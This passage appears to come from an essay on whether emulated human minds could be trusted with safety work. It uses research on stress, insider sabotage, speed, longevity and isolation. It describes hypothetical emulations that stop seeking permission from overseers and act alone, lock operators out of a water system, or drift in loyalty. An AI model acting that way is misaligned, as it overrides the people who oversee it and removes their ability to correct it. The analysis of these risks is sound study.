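Stress may make people most helpful when someone needs help immediately. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* reviews evidence that stress can promote empathy and altruism, and challenges the usual view that it causes aggression. A stressed emulation might respond well to a flood but still neglect the routine maintenance that would have prevented it.

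None of these experiments deals with suffering that lasts for years. Some people who have suffered badly devote themselves to sparing others the same thing, and some become bitter. Researchers cannot ethically make volunteers miserable for years to see which response is more common. Shields and colleagues left chronic stress out of their review partly for this reason. Studies of survivors can show what some people became, but those who join charities or agree to interviews may be the ones who coped best. Solitary confinement and polar expeditions last longer than the experiments, but the main hardship in both is isolation.

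### Mental illness and violence

Another fear is that an emulation that became mentally ill would also become dangerous. Large population studies have changed the view, generally held by experts in the 1980s, that people with schizophrenia and other psychoses are no more violent than anyone else. *Schizophrenia and Violence* (Fazel, Gulati and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 20 studies and found a higher risk of violence among people with these illnesses, partly because more of them also abused drugs or alcohol, though results varied widely between studies. *Situational Factors Impacting Harmful Behavior Towards Others Related to Mental Health*, which summarises the review, notes that the higher risk extended to homicide and that substance abuse raised it substantially.

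An illness can raise the risk of violence and still leave it low. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 commits a serious assault in a given year, and an illness triples that rate. Then 997 out of 1,000 people with the illness will not commit one that year. Treating them all as dangerous would be unjust, and an operator who treated every ill emulation as an enemy would make the same mistake.

The link with drugs and alcohol is mildly encouraging, because operators need not give an emulation either one, or anything that imitates their effects. The role of other factors is less clear. *Risk Factors for Violence in Psychosis*, a review of 110 studies, describes earlier research as divided over "threat/control-override" symptoms, which are beliefs that other people mean to harm you or that outside forces control your mind. Outsiders really could control an emulation's mind, so its doctors would have to check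 what the operators had done before treating a belief in outside control as a delusion.

Another earlier review identified previous crime, psychotic symptoms and a long period without treatment as potentially important. Operators can shorten that period if they notice the illness quickly.

Studies of violence also miss much of the harm a breakdown could do to an emulation's work. The psychotic emulation that locked its operators out of a city's water supply attacked nobody and thought it was protecting people. A severely depressed one might stop answering alarms. Neither case would appear as violence in crime statistics, though people might die in both.

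### Grievance at work

The nearest human equivalent to a healthy emulation that turns on its operators is probably a skilled employee who sabotages a computer system. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 such incidents that occurred in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The researchers used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each case back from the damage to the moment when the person first thought of sabotage.

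An event or series of events triggered the sabotage in 92% of the cases. Dismissal accounted for 47%, a dispute with a current or former employer for 20%, and a demotion or transfer for 13%. Of the saboteurs, 85% already had a grievance, usually about work, and 84% acted at least partly for revenge. Most held technical jobs, and 57% were given system administrator privileges when they were hired.

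One administrator, who had built and run a defence manufacturer's computer network alone, was angry that the company had reduced his role. He moved the software that controlled its manufacturing onto a single server, then bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. The company later dismissed him for abusing his coworkers. A logic bomb, a hidden program he had set to do damage later, then deleted the last copy of the software. The company put its losses at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

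His judgement about his own interests may have been poor, but he was still competent. Most of the saboteurs (62%) also planned how to harm the organisation. The threat of punishment did little to deter them, since 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be. This should worry an operator who relies on the threat of deletion to control an angry emulation.

Before the attack, 80% of the saboteurs had caused concern through lateness, arguments, poor work or other behaviour, and in 31% of cases somebody else knew something of the person's plans or activities. This seems more hopeful than the earlier example of an emulation that works perfectly while it waits for revenge. But Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and nearly all the saboteurs faced criminal charges. The sample would therefore leave out people who hid their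 anger well and never came under suspicion.

The sample also cannot show how often a grievance leads to sabotage. In a hypothetical workforce of 100,000 with 20 saboteurs, 17 of the saboteurs (85%, as in the study) would have had a grievance beforehand. If 30,000 employees have a grievance, about 1 in 1,800 of them commits sabotage, compared with about 1 in 23,000 of the rest. Grievance then goes with a thirteenfold increase in risk, although sabotage remains rare. But if 85,000 employees have a grievance, the rate is 1 in 5,000 in both groups, so grievance makes no difference to the risk. The study would find the same 85% in either case, because it did not look at aggrieved employees who did nothing.

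Its figure for revenge needs similar care. Keeney and colleagues included only cases where the main aim was to damage the organisation or harm a person, and left out those where it was money or theft, so revenge was bound to be common among the cases that remained. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) later modelled 54 cases of sabotage from a collection of 150 insider crimes, so most of the insiders in that collection had committed some other kind of crime.

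Research on ordinary employees avoids part of this problem because it includes people who behave well. Psychologists compare how fairly employees think they are treated with their counterproductive behaviour, which ranges from skipping work to theft and sabotage. *Predicting counterproductive work behaviors*, a meta-analysis covering 9,897 people, found less of this behaviour among those who felt fairly treated. *The Role of Justice in Organizations*, which covered 64,757 people, found that counterproductive behaviour was mainly related to procedural justice, meaning whether decisions are made fairly rather than whether people like the outcome. An emulation might likewise accept a reset that followed an agreed procedure but resent one that its operators imposed without one.

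Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) pooled 493 samples to study how fairness at work affects behaviour. They found that fairness improved people's work and helpfulness partly through trust in the employer and commitment to the organisation. They did not find that trust and commitment also linked fairness to harmful behaviour. Surveys of an emulation's trust and commitment might therefore give little warning of harm.

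These findings are correlations, so unfair treatment may not be the whole cause. A hostile person may be quick to see injustice and also behave badly, and somebody disciplined for theft may decide afterwards that the employer is unfair. Still, the meta-analyses and the sabotage cases both suggest that unfair treatment contributes to misconduct, and people's own explanations often do too. One website designer told investigators that he had vandalised his company's site because he was angry about being suspended.

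### How strong premise 4 is

The human evidence does not support the strong form of premise 4, that distress usually makes people untrustworthy. The best-supported effect of acute stress, impaired working memory, is small except when the task is demanding. Severe stress can badly damage recognition of faces. The effects of stress on risk-taking and generosity are mixed. Perceived injustice is associated with worse behaviour, but most of that behaviour is far less serious than sabotage, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often the worst of it occurs.

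The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that distress and grievance make some serious failures more likely. That may be enough for the argument against trusting emulations, because a small drop in average performance can cause a proportionally larger rise in extreme failures. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and stress lowers everyone's by 0.2 standard deviations, about its average effect on working memory. A lapse so severe that only 1.3 in 1,000 unstressed people would commit it would then occur in 2.6 in 1,000 stressed people, nearly twice as many, even though the typical person's performance would hardly change. Real performance may not follow this curve, and the experiments were too small to show whether it does.

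These studies were also too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 2,486 people in Shields and colleagues' review had done anything catastrophic, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 800, at the 95% confidence level. The stress they examined also lasted only minutes or hours.

Whether such odds are acceptable depends on what the person controls. At the invented rate of 1 saboteur in 1,800 aggrieved employees, if each saboteur did $10 million of damage, as the defence manufacturer's administrator did, the expected loss would be less than $6,000 per aggrieved employee. A large employer could absorb that. The administrator did so much damage because he had gathered the only copies of the software where he alone could destroy them. An emulation no angrier than he was, and no more likely to act on it, could do harm that no employer could pay for if it were in charge of a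 country's power grid or the training of a more capable AI.

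## High speed and very long subjective lives

An emulation's speed-up factor is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain. Multiplying outside time by this factor gives subjective time, the time that passes for the emulation. Salamon imagined a factor of 1,000, which the economist Hanson (2016) treats as typical in *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of emulations. He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed.

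| Time outside | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute (a quick reply) | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Eight hours (a night's sleep) | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| One day | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| One year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

At 10 times human speed, an emulation could deal with its operators much as people deal with someone who is slow to reply. At 1,000 times, ordinary conversation is impossible, because a sentence that takes an operator five seconds to say would last 83 minutes for the emulation.

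These figures suggest that speed could cause trouble in three ways. Outside help, news and oversight arrive late. A short run by the operators' clock can contain years of distress that nobody notices. A single mind may also live far longer than any human has.

### Whether speed itself does harm

A computer runs an emulation by working out the brain's next state from its present state and whatever its senses are receiving, then doing so again. A higher speed shortens each step as measured from outside but changes nothing in the step itself. If the same inputs arrive at the same steps, the emulation will think and do the same things at 1,000 times human speed as at human speed. (If the model includes random noise, the odds stay the same.)

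A mind whose body, surroundings and companions all ran at its own speed would therefore not notice that it was running fast, and a kettle would still seem to take three minutes to boil. Any harm has to come from a mismatch between the mind and what it deals with, or from the length of time it lives through. Operators could therefore learn something from a trial at human speed. Someone who stays well for a month in the trial should do equally well for a subjective month at 1,000 times that speed, provided everything around them speeds up too.

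But speeding up the surroundings takes a lot of computing power. To this emulation, a three-gigahertz computer would seem to run at three megahertz, about as fast as a home computer of the early 1980s. A simulated room that needs 60 new images a second for a human viewer would need 60,000 for the emulation. An operator short of hardware would be tempted to simplify the room. In online discussions of minds a million times faster than ours, one writer imagined such a mind in the dark with a slow text terminal, because no graphics hardware could keep up. Another thought this would be similar to being stuck in a basement with an old computer and an internet connection, which is still worrying if the stay lasts for decades.

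### A slow world outside

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses the problem using a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes for every day outside. The characters use the chamber to train for fights. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it for real people, because it would be a "super-supermax prison" for its occupants. They couldn't leave before the year was up or send a message, and they would have only what they had brought with them.

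High pay might still attract volunteers, as it does to oil rigs, but their work would suffer. A researcher might wait subjective months for the answer to one email. People are also worse at finding faults in their own ideas than in other people's, so someone working alone can waste a long time on a mistake that a colleague would have spotted. Working in a group would help, but the whole group can make the same mistake. Gwern thinks that academics who shut themselves away for a millennium would almost certainly waste their talents, which is a reason to doubt that Salamon's four thousand years of safety research would go well.

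Gwern then argues that an emulation would escape most of these drawbacks. It could use the internet, though at 365 times human speed a page that loads in one second would seem to take more than six minutes. While waiting, it could switch to another task or, if it had nothing to do, slow itself to real time. It could rely on the outside world's power stations and factories, and it wouldn't age.

Gwern wrote this to show that fast minds would be economically useful, but the same freedoms would also make waiting easier to bear. An emulation would have these freedoms only if its operators allowed them. Operators who didn't yet trust an emulation might well cut it off from the internet and forbid it to change its own speed. If they were also racing a competitor, they would keep it on one urgent task. Those precautions would recreate the conditions of the chamber, and because the emulation wouldn't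 age, there would be no natural limit to how long it could stay there.

Delay also makes oversight harder to obey. Suppose an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed is supervising an AI, sees something suspicious, and asks an outside committee for permission to shut the AI down. Even if the committee replies within two hours, the emulation will have experienced a wait of 83 days. If this happens with every hard decision, even a loyal emulation will be tempted to stop asking. It might do so without any distress, because acting alone seems the responsible choice.

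### Companions at the same speed

Hanson expects emulations to deal with much of this by spending time with others who run at their own speed. In *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reasons that emulations who often talk to each other benefit from matching speeds, so a few standard speeds would become common. In the book he suggests that neighbouring speeds would differ by a factor of about eight, so to a faster emulation, one a step slower would seem to take about eight minutes to give a one-minute answer.

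Hanson estimates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is no more than 15 kilometres apart. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that far and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second. By the same calculation, at a million times human speed their hardware would have to be within 15 metres.

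Emulations running at different speeds might still be attached to each other. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book describes a hypothetical couple whose relationship suffers when he takes a job at 10,000 times human speed and her employer won't pay for more than 100. He now waits 100 minutes for every minute she spends replying. She agrees that a fast copy of her can keep him company when he is lonely. This helps him, but the original is still absent from most of the life he now experiences.

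Hanson's remedy is to move the slower emulation to faster hardware for the length of a meeting. Biological operators can't be sped up this way, so a fast emulation must slow down to talk to them. During an hour's conversation at human speed, almost six weeks would pass for its friends. Weekly conversations would soon make it a stranger to its own community, but without any it would know its operators only through delayed messages.

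Same-speed companions would spare an emulation much of the loneliness, but they could also change its loyalties. The *Introduction* to Hanson's book predicts that emulations running at different speeds would have different cultures and that faster ones would have higher status. In one outside year, a community running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a thousand years of its own history, and most English speakers can't read the English of a thousand years ago. Its members might be sane, happy and kind to each other while feeling little in common with the people who started them.

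### Distress that nobody notices

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience just over seven years in the 63 hours between six o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning. If its operators go home for the weekend and read its complaint on Monday, it may reasonably conclude that they ignored it for seven years. A depression lasting six subjective months would begin and end in less than four and a half hours. The emulation might have recovered before anyone looked, but any decisions it made while ill would stand. To check on it once every subjective day, a supervisor would have to look every 86 seconds, which in practice means relying on software or other fast minds.

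High speed also makes rare breakdowns likely within a short period of outside time. Let *p* be the chance of a breakdown in one subjective year, *k* the speed-up factor and *t* the outside time in years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one breakdown is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*kt*). Suppose the risk is 1% per subjective year. A person at human speed has a 1% chance of breaking down during the next year. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has the same risk per subjective year, but it has a 57% chance of breaking down during the next month, which contains about 83 subjective years, and is almost certain to break down within a year. An operator who chose someone because they had been well for twenty years would have evidence about only the emulation's first week, which contains about 19 subjective years.

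Speed can also help with recovery. *Slate Star Codex* describes an emulation that works at human speed and takes a week's holiday at 1,000 times that speed, missing ten minutes of work. An emulation that already worked at 1,000 times human speed could take a month off during its operators' lunch hour. Operators in a hurry therefore have less excuse than most employers for refusing rest, as long as they can tell when an emulation needs it.

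### Whether old minds become rigid

After 31 days at 1,000 times human speed, an emulation of a 40-year-old would be subjectively older than any human on record. Its simulated cells need not decay, but Hanson expects its mind to age because he thinks complex systems that have adapted to one setting become fragile and hard to adapt to another. In the book, he predicts that within a few subjective centuries an emulation will be unable to compete with younger ones. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he estimates a useful career of perhaps one century, after which an emulation would retire to a much slower speed or end.

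An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a century in about five weeks of outside time. If the shorter estimate is right, no single researcher could work usefully for all of Salamon's four thousand years. The project would need about forty researchers in succession, and each would have to learn what the previous one had done.

Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, disputes the whole idea. Human brains lose neurons, suffer inflammation and run short of hormones, but none of this has to happen in a computer. Heavy revision doesn't ruin software either. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was at first. It survives because its makers divide it into parts they can change separately, and Lemire thinks the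 brain is divided in a similar way. A person can also forget how to play the flute without forgetting anything else, so old knowledge needn't slow new learning.

In his reply, *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson distinguished a system's content, which is easy to change or add to, from its architecture, which is not. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. He thinks Lemire's examples have lasted because their basic design still suits the job. When a job needs a different design, programmers usually start again.

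Lemire seems to be right about human ageing. Muscles and livers also decline with age, and nobody attributes that to learning. But Linux is a weak comparison for an emulation, because its programmers understand its parts well enough to replace them, and nobody understands a brain that well. Data on older people can't separate the effects of experience from those of physical damage, since both increase with age. The Stanford Center on Longevity reports that fluid intelligence, which includes processing speed and abstract thinking, peaks around age 20, while a broader measure that includes moral reasoning and emotional intelligence peaks at about 55 to 60. Neither finding shows how a mind with undamaged cells would perform at 150.

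Rigidity would damage some kinds of trustworthiness more than others. Hanson expects older emulations to be more conscientious and composed, with stronger attachments and less inclination to lie, extrapolating from how people change as they age. Such a mind could be excellent at guarding a system it knew well but poor at judging a new kind of AI. High speed would reduce this problem somewhat, because the outside world would change little during the subjectively century-long career of an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

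### Boredom or a change of character

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person who lived long enough would find life intolerable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir that stopped her ageing at 42. At 342, she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take any more. An emulation of a 42-year-old running at 1,000 times human speed would live through another 300 subjective years in under four months.

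Williams thought that people keep going because of their categorical desires, the ones that give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. If Makropulos keeps the same character, she will eventually have done everything that a person of that character could care about. If her character changes enough to give her new desires, it is unclear why the person she was should look forward to that life as her own. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) explains that Williams considered neither outcome desirable, and so concluded that no immortal life is desirable for beings like us.

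This is a greater problem for an operator than for the person living the life. Someone might be glad to turn slowly into a different person, as most people do between 15 and 50. But the operator trusted the emulation because of the character it had when scanned, and loses that reason for trust if the character changes. Even if the character lasts, the emulation may stop caring about its work and the people who depend on it.

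John Martin Fischer gave the best-known reply in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A self-exhausting pleasure is one that people want only once, such as climbing a mountain just to prove they can. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) mentions food, music, art and sex as pleasures that people want for their own sake. A restatement of the 1994 argument on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) stresses that repeatable pleasures have to be spaced out and not repeated mechanically. If a varied, well-spaced mix of experiences doesn't become boring in 80 years, Fischer sees no reason why it must in an endless life.

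Fischer seems right that boredom is avoidable, but an emulation's operators would decide whether it got the mixture he describes. Hanson imagines emulations working perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, and very fast ones spending a whole lifetime on a single piece of software. Fischer's argument gives no reason to think these emulations would stay interested.

Curiosity may last better than pleasure. 1000-Word Philosophy gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works and may never run out of things to learn. An emulated safety researcher might stay curious in the same way, at least while the research was going well. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish desires about one's own experiences from desires about other people, and a parent's wish to see a child do well needn't wear out through repetition. But love for people outside is harder to keep up at high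 speed, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 8,000 subjective years for a ten-year-old daughter outside to turn 18.

Williams's critics have mostly asked whether an endless life must be boring. An emulation's life would be finite, so the relevant question is whether boredom is likely within a few centuries. Hauskeller's *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021) defends Williams's view for lives that are merely very long. Gorman concludes more moderately that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Operators could make that bet on other people's behalf by running many different people for three subjective centuries each, in under four months, and keeping those who were still happy. The others would already have lived through becoming unhappy.

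*Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither Williams's side nor its opponents have firm grounds for their claims. No human has lived for 200 years, so no one can report what such a life is like. There are also no data on whether a brain's memory would fill up after several centuries, or on what it would lose if it did. Some forgetting might be welcome because it would make old pleasures fresh again, but an emulation might also forget why it had made a promise.

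Slow personality change is just as uncertain. Suppose a trait such as concern for strangers shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation every decade. Over 60 years of adult life, that comes to at most 0.6 standard deviations, which friends might attribute to age. Over a thousand years, the typical total would be about one standard deviation if each decade's shift went up or down at random, and ten if the shifts all went the same way. A shift of ten would put the emulation outside the range of human character. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, or whether something would stop the drift. An operator who had good reason to trust an emulation in January would have much less reason by December, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

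## Isolation from other minds

Even at human speed, an emulation could be isolated. Operators who did not yet trust it might run it on a closed system, with no internet connection and few messages in or out. It might be the first of its kind, or its only companions, however many, might be copies of the same person. These situations are likely to coincide. Operators will know least about the first emulation, so they will have the most reason to seal it off, and copying it would be the quickest way to give it companions.

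Some people have lived in comparable isolation. Prisoners' mental health tends to worsen or fail to improve in solitary confinement, while crews at Antarctic stations and in simulated spacecraft mostly cope well.

### Solitary confinement

*Shrinking the footprint of the criminal legal system* describes solitary confinement as 22 to 24 hours a day in a noisy cell no bigger than six feet by nine, often without daylight. About 48,000 people were living like this in 2021, and a tenth of people in solitary had been there for three years.

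Researchers have long disagreed about how much harm solitary confinement does. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian reported anxiety, confused thinking, hallucinations and paranoia among 14 prisoners he had examined. His study was a case series with no comparison group, and the prisoners were suing over their conditions, so they had a reason to emphasize their symptoms.

A year-long study for the Colorado Department of Corrections, published in 2010, however, found that prisoners in long-term segregation deteriorated less than the researchers had expected. Other experts have criticised the study heavily. One weakness, described by Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020) in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, is that both the segregated prisoners and the comparison group had first spent time in disciplinary segregation while they waited for a hearing, so the comparison group had been alone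 too. Among prisoners with a mental illness, ten of those in segregation (20%) reported harming themselves or thinking about it, compared with two (8%) in the general prison population, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

The Colorado study was nevertheless influential, supplying between 48% and 67% of the results on psychological symptoms in a 2016 synthesis of the research. Later reviewers disagree about what that synthesis found. Luigi and colleagues say it linked segregation to worse mood, but Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, say it found effects on anxiety and general health and none on mood.

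In their own meta-analysis, Luigi and colleagues gave the Colorado study no more weight than the others. They found 13 studies that compared isolated prisoners with other prisoners, covering 382,440 people, but could pool only five, with 4,517 people, for psychological symptoms. Prisoners who had been in solitary scored 0.45 standard deviations worse, so the average one had worse symptoms than about 67% of the other prisoners. The differences were similar for mood (0.41), psychotic symptoms (0.35) and hostility (0.38). Full psychotic disorders seem to be rare, and psychotic experiences may not last long after isolation ends.

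Mentally ill prisoners are more likely to be put in solitary confinement, which could explain some of the difference. It probably does not explain all of it, because the overall difference rose to 0.51 when Luigi and colleagues removed the one sample made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners. Some of the harm may also be a failure to recover. In a Danish study, isolated prisoners stayed anxious and depressed for up to three months while other prisoners improved. In a Canadian study, however, isolated prisoners improved over two months, as the others did.

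The largest figures concern self-harm. Giguère and colleagues describe a 2014 study of 134,188 people in New York's jails, in which disciplinary confinement raised the odds of self-harm about tenfold. Some prisoners may have hurt themselves partly to get out of the cell, and not only because they were distressed. A 2023 survey in Louisiana's state prisons found that each additional 90 days in disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by only 3%. Most of the studies that Luigi and colleagues reviewed did not record how long people had been isolated, so nobody can say with confidence how long a typical person can tolerate isolation.

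### Antarctic winters and simulated flights to Mars

Antarctic winter crews live for six to nine months without resupply, evacuation or new arrivals, according to *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*. Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed the research on polar crews in *The Lancet* in 2008. The USC School of Social Work, where Palinkas was a professor, summarized their findings: as many as half of expeditioners may have spells of depression, poor sleep, memory loss, anger or conflict, but only 5% have symptoms severe enough to need medication or therapy. *The Psychologist* gives about the same rate of psychiatric disorder for Antarctic stations, but adds that these people had already passed strict screening, which makes the low rate less impressive.

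Crews also tend to get along less well as the winter goes on. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter*, 96% of expeditioners rated their team as at least moderately close-knit in April, but only 58% did in September. The share who noticed at least moderate personal conflict rose from 30% in the first month to 73% in the sixth. Scores on one standard questionnaire about anxiety and stress did not change over the same winter, while scores for tension and anger rose on another. An operator who relied on a single questionnaire could easily miss worsening relations within a team.

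The longest simulated space flight was Mars-500, in which six healthy men spent 520 days sealed in a 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of their weekly questionnaires and alertness tests, along with sleep data from wrist monitors. All six men finished, and there was no major emergency. On average they were not depressed and reported little stress.

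The six men varied a lot around the average, though, and their differences appeared early and lasted. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, although they reached a mild or moderate level in only eight weeks out of 74. Another developed insomnia that worsened during the mission, and he made 64% of the crew's lapses in the alertness test. Two more drifted away from the crew's normal sleeping hours, so for a fifth of the mission at least one of them was asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others were asleep. Only two of the six showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress.

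The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. The depressed man and the insomniac accounted for 85% of these conflicts. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more autonomy might reduce conflict with the people outside. They also mention an earlier experiment in Moscow in which one man walked out on day 63, probably because of a quarrel at a New Year's party. The crews in that experiment, unlike the Mars-500 crew, had not trained together beforehand.

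NASA has since run two 378-day missions in a mock Mars base in Houston, under a project called CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog). Four volunteers completed the first mission in July 2024, and Suzanne Bell of NASA told Texas Standard that the crew had been able to "remain intact" throughout. A second crew of four came out on 31 October 2026. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) reports that they lived without windows or real-time calls to family and friends. Their messages took up to 22 minutes each way, and for two weeks they had a simulated loss of all contact, according to *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026). NASA has not said when it will publish results from this mission. The public knows that both crews finished, but much less about their condition by the end.

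### Why crews do better than prisoners

Prisoners and crews differ in almost everything that might matter, and an emulation sealed off on its own would share some conditions with each.

| Condition | Solitary confinement | Polar and simulated space crews | One sealed emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The prison decides | Volunteers | The original person may have agreed before the scan |
| Purpose | Little to do | Research, repairs, exploration | Probably demanding work |
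| Companions | Almost none | Three or more | None |
| End date | Often long or uncertain | Known from the start | Whenever the operators trust it |
| Screening | None, and mental illness is common | Strict | Probably strict |

Consent matters a lot to the people involved. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer on the second CHAPEA crew, described the year as "living in captivity of our own free will" (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). Luigi and colleagues excluded studies of prisoners who had asked to go into solitary, so their figures cover only isolation that somebody else imposed.

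Crews also live more comfortably. Each CHAPEA volunteer had about 425 square feet, roughly eight times as much as the largest of the solitary cells described above. Luigi and colleagues cite evidence that hostile staff may trouble isolated prisoners as much as the isolation does. Volunteers on simulated missions aren't treated with contempt, and people usually applaud them when they come out.

These studies cannot show how much of the difference is due to companions alone, because all the conditions change together. None of them includes a willing, healthy, busy person who spends a year with nobody. Research on ordinary prisoners offers some evidence, since none of them chose to be there. Luigi and colleagues report that prisoners who lack social support and get no visits are more likely to be depressed, and that restricted visits are also associated with psychosis. The cause could run the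 other way, since depressed or psychotic people may discourage visitors. Still, the findings suggest that company matters even among people who are all confined without their consent.

### Alone, in a team or among copies

An emulation alone in a sealed system would be in the worst position. Its operators could choose a stable person to scan, get that person's agreement and provide worthwhile work, which would spare the emulation some of what prisoners go through. But consent given before the scan is weaker than the Mars-500 crew's, because those men could leave on any day, and knowing this may have made it easier to stay. An emulation that wanted to quit could do so only if its operators agreed to stop it.

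Operators could keep an emulation company. If it ran at human speed, a few people working in shifts could talk to it all day. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Anders Sandberg has asked whether an emulation might have a right to live in real time, so that it could deal properly with people outside. But running in real time would give up the speed that Salamon's strategy relies on, and the emulation's only friends would be the people confining it. The Mars-500 crew quarrelled with mission control five times as often as with each other, and unlike a lone emulation, they could complain to each other afterwards.

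A sealed team of emulations of different people would be much more like the crews who spend a winter in isolation, which is encouraging. At least one member would probably still struggle. If 5% of people need treatment during an isolated winter, and one member's illness doesn't affect another's, there is a 40% chance that at least one person in a team of ten will need it. But unlike a lone emulation, a sick member would have teammates who could notice, take over the work and look after them.

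A team of emulations, like a community of fast emulations, could be happy without being loyal to its operators. Evidence from isolated human crews would also cover only a short period of operation, because a team running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 520 days, the length of the Mars-500 isolation experiment, in about half a day. A team also requires several scanned people, which the first group to make an emulation may not have.

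That group could, however, make copies. Copies of one person would share every memory up to the moment of copying and then diverge. Nobody has lived with a copy of themselves, so there is no direct evidence on whether copies would count as company. Identical twins are the nearest human case, but each twin has separate memories from birth and usually grows up among other people.

Copies of an emulation could probably meet some of its needs for company. A copy could be very good at sympathy, since it would know exactly what its companion had given up and which jokes might help. It could also share the work and raise the alarm in an emergency. But at first the copies would have no new stories to tell each other, because they would all have the same memories. Giving them different jobs would gradually give them more to talk about, although they would still have much the same tastes and temperament.

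Copies would be weakest at correcting each other. If an isolated emulation starts to suspect that its operators are reading its private notes, a different person might find this unlikely and say so. A copy has the same history with the operators and the same habits of suspicion, so it may well find the idea convincing, and each could then treat the other's agreement as confirmation. Agreement among ten copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten different people, but it might not feel that way to the copies. But hearing one's own worry from someone else might make it sound silly. People find faults in other people's ideas more easily than in their own, as Gwern noted about researchers who work alone, and nobody knows whether a copy's idea would feel like one's own or like someone else's.

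In the Mars-500 isolation experiment, the two men who stayed well throughout were also the two whom the six-man crew most often named as the people they talked to. Six copies of either man might have made a steadier crew than the real one, but six copies of the crew member who was depressed would have had nobody steady to turn to. Operators who fill a system with copies of one person are relying on that person's temperament to keep the whole group stable.

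They might also find it harder to tell that the bet was failing. Before the mission, the Mars-500 men took a test of how much they shaded the truth to make a good impression. The man who later reported depression had by far the lowest score, 25 out of 100, while the others scored between 56 and 81. Basner and colleagues point out that some of the others may have had similar symptoms and not admitted them. In a crew of six different people, one frank man at least showed that the mission could make someone depressed, whereas six copies of a man who hid his troubles would probably all hide the same ones and give matching reports.

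Evidence from humans favours a team of different people over a single emulation. Copies of one person probably fall between the two, and would be the best choice only if that person were exceptionally steady.

### Sealing a mind off and keeping it sane

Keeping an untested emulation in a closed system is a sensible precaution, because the emulation might be dangerous and the closed system limits the damage it can do. But if the emulation is alone there, it is subject to isolation, which is known to harm people and is associated with hostility, the very thing the operators fear. Prison authorities defend solitary confinement as a way to keep order, but the studies that Luigi and colleagues cite found that it failed to reduce misconduct, and some suggest that it increases misconduct.

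While the system stays sealed, the outside world may not notice the harm. The risk grows when the operators open it and give power to a mind that has just been isolated. In a study of 229,274 people that Luigi and colleagues rate as high quality, former prisoners who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely as other former prisoners to die by suicide within a year of release. Some prisons now return people to ordinary company in stages so that sudden contact does not overwhelm them. A project racing against competitors might be tempted to skip this and put the emulation straight to work.

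Isolation also makes the emulation harder to judge. If it becomes withdrawn or hostile while sealed off, its operators cannot tell whether they chose the wrong person to emulate or the isolation caused the change. They should keep the system closed if they chose the wrong person, but let the emulation have contact with others if isolation is the cause. If they take the hostility as proof that the isolation was needed, they will probably make it worse. If the emulation stays calm, they learn that it can bear being alone, but not how it would behave with real power and other people around.

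Operators could find out whether isolation itself changes an emulation's behavior by running an experiment that nobody can run on prisoners. They could start two copies from the same saved state, leave one alone, give the other companions, and compare their behavior. Because both copies would begin with the same character, any difference beyond chance would come from the isolation. However, the operators would be deliberately doing something to one copy that they expected to hurt it, and that copy might later learn why.

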